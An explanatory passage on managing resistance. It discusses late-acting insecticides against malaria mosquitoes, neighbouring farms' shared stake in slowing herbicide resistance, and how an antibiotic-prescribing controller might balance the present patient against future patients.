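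Until resistance spreads, the late-acting insecticide would allow more disease than the fast one, leaving 5.8% of infectious bites rather than 0.2%. Households would also notice less benefit, because young mosquitoes would keep biting and the product might not kill bedbugs. The parasite might also evolve to develop faster inside the mosquito. Read and colleagues doubt that this would be a serious problem. Mosquitoes' short lives already favour faster development, so the fact that parasites haven't evolved it suggests that faster ones are less infectious.

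Meanwhile, an official test encouraged companies to develop insecticides that kill quickly. In 2009, the World Health Organization's laboratory standard required an insecticide to kill 80% of young females within 24 hours. A company that optimized its insecticides for this test would have rejected the late-acting ones. *Insights from agriculture for the management of insecticide resistance in disease vectors* traces the preference for fast killing to agriculture, where most of these products originated.

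Fungi are one possible way to apply the idea. Read and colleagues report that some kill mosquitoes 7 to 14 days after contact. *Prospective malaria control using entomopathogenic fungi* notes that farmers already use strains of two suitable species. Kamiya, Paton and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting malaria parasites inside mosquitoes*, consider targeting the parasites instead, by using antimalarial drugs on them while they are in the mosquito. They argue that this could hold up better against resistance.

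The approach works only if the organisms that cause the harm differ from those that do most of the reproducing. This is rarely true of weeds, because the plants that take the most light and water from a crop also tend to produce the most seed.

### When susceptibility is shared

Everyone who uses a treatment draws on the same supply of susceptible organisms. Suppose ten farms share one weed population, and each earns 8 units a season with restrained spraying. A farm that sprays harshly gains 2 units but speeds up resistance, which costs each of the ten farms, including itself, 0.5. Its net gain is 1.5, so a controller that maximizes only that farm's profit will spray harshly. If all ten farms do the same, each gains 2 and loses 5, and so earns 5 instead of 8. The result is the same if one program runs all ten farms but maximizes each farm's profit separately.

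Livingston and colleagues calculated the effect for two neighbouring farms whose weed seeds spread from one to the other. The table gives one grower's yearly return per acre.

| Crop and grower's choice | Neighbour manages resistance | Neighbour ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Corn and soybeans: manages | $378.36 | $336.19 |
| Corn and soybeans: ignores | $319.44 | $311.77 |
| Soybeans only: manages | $182.70 | $154.85 |
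| Soybeans only: ignores | $158.79 | $154.82 |

The conflict is milder here than among the ten farms, because managing resistance pays whatever the neighbour does. But a careless neighbour can remove nearly all the benefit, leaving a soybean grower with a gain of only 4 cents an acre. If managing resistance also took $5 worth of extra effort that the model leaves out, each soybean grower would do best to copy the other. Two growers could then keep ignoring resistance indefinitely, although both would earn more if both managed it.

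A second article in Choices cites evidence that some farmers leave resistance unmanaged because they think managing it is futile unless their neighbours do so too. In a survey of 251 farmers, Atallah and colleagues found that those whose neighbours had weedy fields were less willing to adopt weeding robots. However, Livingston and colleagues report that soybean growers who believed their efforts would work better if neighbours joined in used 17% more resistance-management practices than similar growers.

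Agricultural Policy Review points out that the importance of cooperation depends on how far the pest moves. An economist quoted in Scientific American's *Weeds Are Winning the War against Herbicide Resistance* says that people once thought weeds moved too little to matter, but that research has shown they are "still mobile enough" to spread resistance. However, the Illinois survey of waterhemp did not find that nearby resistant fields were an important predictor of resistance.

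In Yu's model of two farms, a planner who counts both farms' profits adopts robots earlier than a farmer who counts only one. The difference shrinks as the farms get farther apart. Growers can fill the planner's role themselves by agreeing on rules, and some in Arkansas and North Carolina have started to work together. Regulators can also act before a product reaches farms. *Herbicide Resistance* (2016) reports that concern about resistant weeds was already changing how governments approve new herbicide-tolerant crops.

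### One patient or many

Farmers can settle such conflicts with money, but a controller that prescribes antibiotics may have to choose between one person's health and other people's health. In one of the simulations described earlier, the learned controllers kept resistance low partly by leaving infected low-risk patients untreated.

There are good reasons to put the present patient first. The doctor knows that this person is ill, whereas the harm to later patients is an estimate. Patients also need to trust that a prescriber is on their side. If they suspected a system of withholding treatment for the sake of strangers, they might exaggerate their symptoms or buy antibiotics elsewhere. And it seems unfair to ask a sick person to go without a drug that others use carelessly, especially when one course adds so little to resistance.

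The opposing argument is that many small effects add up. Suppose that an antibiotic shortens one person's illness by a day but lengthens the illnesses of 100,000 later patients by an average of ten seconds each. Together, the later patients are ill for more than eleven extra days. Some of them would have a serious complaint, because resistance does not spread its harm evenly. Most would lose nothing, but a few would have an infection that the drug could no longer cure. Later patients have no say in the decision, and today's patients benefit from drugs that still work partly because earlier doctors prescribed them sparingly.

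Livingston and colleagues discounted farm income by a factor of 0.95 a year, which makes a loss 50 years away count for 8% of the same loss today. This is reasonable for money, because people can invest it in the meantime, but much harder to defend for deaths unless the discount reflects real uncertainty, such as the chance that a new drug will have replaced the old one by then.

One compromise is for a public body to decide which drugs to hold in reserve and when doctors may use them, while the controller chooses the best treatment for each patient within those rules. This protects later patients without asking the prescriber to weigh them against the person being treated. It also makes the trade-off public, whereas a weight inside a cost function is easy to overlook. But general rules are crude, and some patients who would benefit greatly from a reserved drug will not meet the conditions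 for it.

Charging for the harm to others would be more flexible. In the ten-farm example, harsh spraying does 4.5 units of harm to the other nine farms, and a fee of that size would make it unprofitable. A farm with an unusually severe infestation could still pay the fee and spray harshly. A similar fee on antibiotics would mostly burden patients who are poor or often ill, so a health service would have more reason to ration by medical need than by price.
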